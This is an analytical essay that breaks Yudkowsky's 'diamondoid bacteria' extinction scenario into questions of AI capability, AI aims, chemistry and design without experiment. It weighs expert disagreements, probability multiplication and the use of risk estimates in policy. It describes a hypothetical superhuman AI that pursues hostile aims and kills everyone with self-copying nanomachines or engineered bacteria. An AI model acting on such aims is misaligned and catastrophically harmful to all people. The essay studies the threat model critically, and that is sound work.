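Yudkowsky's best-known example of how superhuman AI could kill everyone uses molecular nanotechnology. In his scenario, the AI designs proteins, gets laboratories to make them, and uses them to build a tiny first factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves from elements in the air. These machines spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, so he is not predicting that it would use this method.

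Nobody is an expert on this whole scenario. It becomes easier to judge once it is divided into four questions, each of which assumes that the answer to the ones before it is yes:

- Will anyone build superhuman AI?
- Would it have aims that give it a reason to kill people?
- Does chemistry allow machines of this kind?
- Could the AI design and build them without many years of experiments?

Forecasters and engineers at AI companies have shown some skill relevant to whether anyone will build superhuman AI, but only in predicting the next few models. The evidence that someone will build it is that AI systems have kept improving, often faster than forecasters expected. Nobody has shown that they can predict whether this will continue until AI is superhuman, or when that would happen.

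Nobody is an expert on what aims a superhuman AI system would have. AI safety researchers know the most about existing systems, and the evidence consists of their experiments on current models and of general arguments such as instrumental convergence. Expertise in chemistry or nanotechnology is irrelevant to this part of the claim.

### The chemistry

Chemists and surface physicists have demonstrated considerable expertise relevant to whether such machines are possible. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, reviews their findings. Yudkowsky had coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" only about two years earlier, but Freitas, Merkle and others had spent years working on the chemistry of building diamond-like structures with a positioned tip. They had hoped to assemble complex structures in large quantities by 2023 and sell nanofactories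 by 2030.

In one of their papers, they simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Attaching the pair to the surface releases energy, so that step is easy. Pulling the tool away is harder, because the atoms reach a lower energy if the pair comes off with the tool than if it stays on the surface. This is Smalley's sticky fingers problem in a specific reaction. A version of the tool that held the pair with germanium atoms failed in four out of five simulated attempts, and a version with silicon failed every time. Two of the tools would also stick to each other if they touched.

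In a later paper, researchers reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal thought this result very unlikely but admitted not knowing enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force to assess it. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* suggested that the first simulation had left out the energy of the atoms' vibrations. A layperson cannot judge between these simulations, but can see that the disagreement is about one reaction and that an experiment could settle it.

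*Grey goo is unlikely* objects more generally that controlling single atoms requires a large, complicated arrangement of other atoms around them, something "very much like an enzyme". If so, artificial machines might share many of the limits of living cells. But cells are molecular machines that can copy themselves, so the question is how much better than a cell an artificial machine could be. Nobody can speak as an expert on the full range of possible designs, because chemists have studied only a minute fraction of them.

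### Design without long experiment

Experimenters know best how often a calculation works in the laboratory. When Moriarty's group tried to work on diamond in 2008, ten months of effort produced only a few poor images of the surface. The tip of a microscope often loses its atomic structure when it touches something as hard as diamond, and the researchers then had to repair it on a metal sample before returning to the diamond. They gave up and switched to silicon. Without a good image they could not have told whether a reaction had worked, so the calculations about the best tool for diamond were of no use to them.

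Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used such tips to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, factories like those Drexler described were at least 60 years away, if they ever arrived.

A LessWrong reader complained that the essay's evidence was mostly irrelevant because it concerned human researchers, while the scenario involves a superhuman one. titotal replied that judging whether an AI could make something requires knowing the physical difficulties of making it. Both are partly right. Two tools that stick together will do so no matter who designed them, but the figure of 60 years is little help in estimating how long a much more capable designer would need.

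The strongest example in Yudkowsky's favour is protein folding. About ten years before titotal's essay, he described a version of the scenario in which the AI begins by working out how to predict a protein's shape. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins, long before any AI was superhuman in general. But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over half a century. Nobody has a comparable collection of results for building diamond with a positioned tip.

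An AI might do without experiments if it could simulate the chemistry accurately. titotal points out that the equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for systems of this size, so chemists use approximations, and a good simulation can still take weeks on a supercomputer. A reader replied that a patient AI could wait weeks or even months. titotal's remarks about AI are now more out of date than those about chemistry. In 2023, AI helped titotal's research mainly by speeding up programming and paperwork, and it can do far more now. But better AI does not by itself show how few experiments a superhuman designer would need, and nobody has expertise on that question.

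### Where two people disagreed

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, divided the question further in a reply to titotal. He thought the essay missed the main point, which was whether a million superintelligences could invent the technology within a few years. The two of them gave these answers:

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying nanofactory of diamond-like material possible? | 80% | 0 to 10% |
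| Is some self-copying machine that surpasses living things possible, in any material? | 95% | Above 95% |
| If so, could a galactic empire of superintelligences build it in a million years? | Of course | Almost certainly |
| Could a million superintelligences do it in a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

Kokotajlo and titotal disagree most about diamond, which the scenario does not need, and they almost agree once any material is allowed. If the claim were not divided into parts, they would seem to disagree about nanotechnology in general. Even their near-agreement is partly a matter of wording, because Kokotajlo meant something dramatically better than life, while titotal had no idea how impressive such a machine could be.

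Kokotajlo and titotal were both guessing about whether it could happen in a few years. Kokotajlo said he had made up his figure and that, as far as he could tell, titotal had done the same.

The argument then moved from chemistry to AI forecasting. Kokotajlo expected a million superintelligences to exist by 2030. titotal called this a wild claim and cited the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as giving only a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, but Cotra had publicly raised her figure to about 35 per cent the year before. titotal also doubted that the superintelligences would cooperate, or that all the people helping them would keep the plan secret. These doubts may be reasonable, but simulating atoms does not qualify anyone to judge them. A reader who trusts titotal about germanium tips should not extend that trust to predictions of when superhuman AI will arrive.

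### Putting the parts back together

Giving each part of a claim a probability and multiplying them can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and assumed a 50 per cent chance of surviving each, which gave him about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump won. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be higher. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

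Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent and warned that averages mislead when the probabilities being multiplied are uncertain over several orders of magnitude. Suppose a claim has four unrelated parts, each equally likely to have a probability of 90 per cent or 10 per cent. The average probability of the whole claim is about 6 per cent, but that figure alone hides how much the probability varies. It is below 1 per cent in 11 cases out of 16, and 66 per cent in one.

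The result is very different if the parts are connected. Suppose one fact, such as how much intelligence can achieve without experiments, makes all four probabilities high or all four low. The whole claim then has an average probability of 33 per cent, although each part still averages 50. Before multiplying, a reader should ask whether evidence for one part would also support the others.

Disproving one part of an argument may also rule out one conclusion but not another. If the chemistry is impossible, Yudkowsky's scenario fails, but a hostile AI might still kill people in another way. One LessWrong reader compared him to a woman who says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She may still be right, the reader wrote, but her listeners should become somewhat less confident that the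 ship will sink.

Another reader answered that she had predicted sabotage, and that the boilers were only one example of what a resourceful saboteur might do. The first reader still has a point, because people who want to persuade others usually choose their clearest example, so its failure is some evidence against the general claim. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the alternatives are to work. If nanotechnology had a 50 per cent chance of working for the AI and the other methods together had an independent 90 per cent chance, ruling out nanotechnology would lower the chance that some method works only from 95 to 90 per cent. If the other methods had only a 20 per cent chance, that chance would fall from 60 to 20 per cent.

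Changing the proposed method also changes who has relevant expertise. Another reader suggested that an AI would not need diamond because highly engineered bacteria could kill everyone. That is a claim about microbiology, so it can't be tested with titotal's simulations or Moriarty's microscope, and the relevant experts are people who study pathogens.

### Decisions that cannot wait

A government cannot postpone every decision about AI until someone has demonstrated expertise in it, because allowing companies to continue developing it is also a decision. The dispute is over whether governments should use risk estimates in the meantime, even though nobody can show that the estimates are reliable.

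Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) against basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They describe the process behind such figures as "speculation" laundered "through pseudo-quantification". They consider three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count similar past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. An astronomer can use physical theory to calculate the risk from an asteroid, but no theory of AI is good enough for a similar calculation. That leaves personal judgement, and for rare events nobody can check whose judgement is reliable. They add that a democratic government owes the people it restricts a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one.

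Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that assigning probabilities even to rare or unique events is useful and can help with policy. Shapira was harsher about the essay Hickman was answering. In the notes to Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), he wrote that it contributed nothing except an example of people misunderstanding "the basics of Bayesian epistemology". For a Bayesian, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, so it does not need a set of similar past cases.

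Shapira is right that people can have such beliefs and act on them, but this does not answer the point about justification. A person may refuse to board a plane because of a hunch, but a government that grounds all planes owes the public a better reason.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the participants' accuracy on shorter-term questions gave no reason to prefer one estimate of extinction risk to another.

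An unreliable estimate can still be good enough for some decisions. A policy is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe (p), multiplied by the share of that risk the policy removes (r) and by the loss from a catastrophe (L), exceeds the cost (C). The lowest probability that justifies the policy is therefore:

p = C / (r × L)

Suppose each of three policies would remove a tenth of the risk, and count the loss as only one year of the world's economic output, roughly $100 trillion. The table compares each policy's threshold with four estimates of the risk by 2100 from the institute's two studies: 20 per cent (the concerned group), 3 per cent (AI experts), 0.38 per cent (superforecasters) and 0.12 per cent (the sceptics).

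| Cost of the policy | Lowest risk that justifies it | Whose estimates justify it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | All four groups |
| $200 billion | 2% | AI experts and the concerned group |
| $1 trillion | 10% | The concerned group only |

It does not matter whose estimate is best for the cheapest policy, but the case for the most expensive one depends almost entirely on it, and there Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong. Counting more than one year of lost output would lower all the thresholds. The tenth may be the most doubtful number, because nobody has shown how much any policy would reduce the risk from a system that does not exist.

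Some policies might increase the risk that AI kills everyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development probably would. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That preference is sensible, but their prediction about restrictions has the same weakness as the estimates they reject. If nobody can reliably estimate the risk, they can't reliably say that a restriction would increase it.

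They developed their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay that recommends making society more resilient to many kinds of harm and making it a policy goal in its own right to reduce uncertainty. Later that year they published an article in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. The two groups still disagreed about how soon AI would transform the world, but they agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI companies should be more transparent and submit to audits, and that governments need people who can follow what the companies are doing. People can support these measures without agreeing on the probability of extinction. A long halt to AI development would require that agreement, and the article did not propose one.
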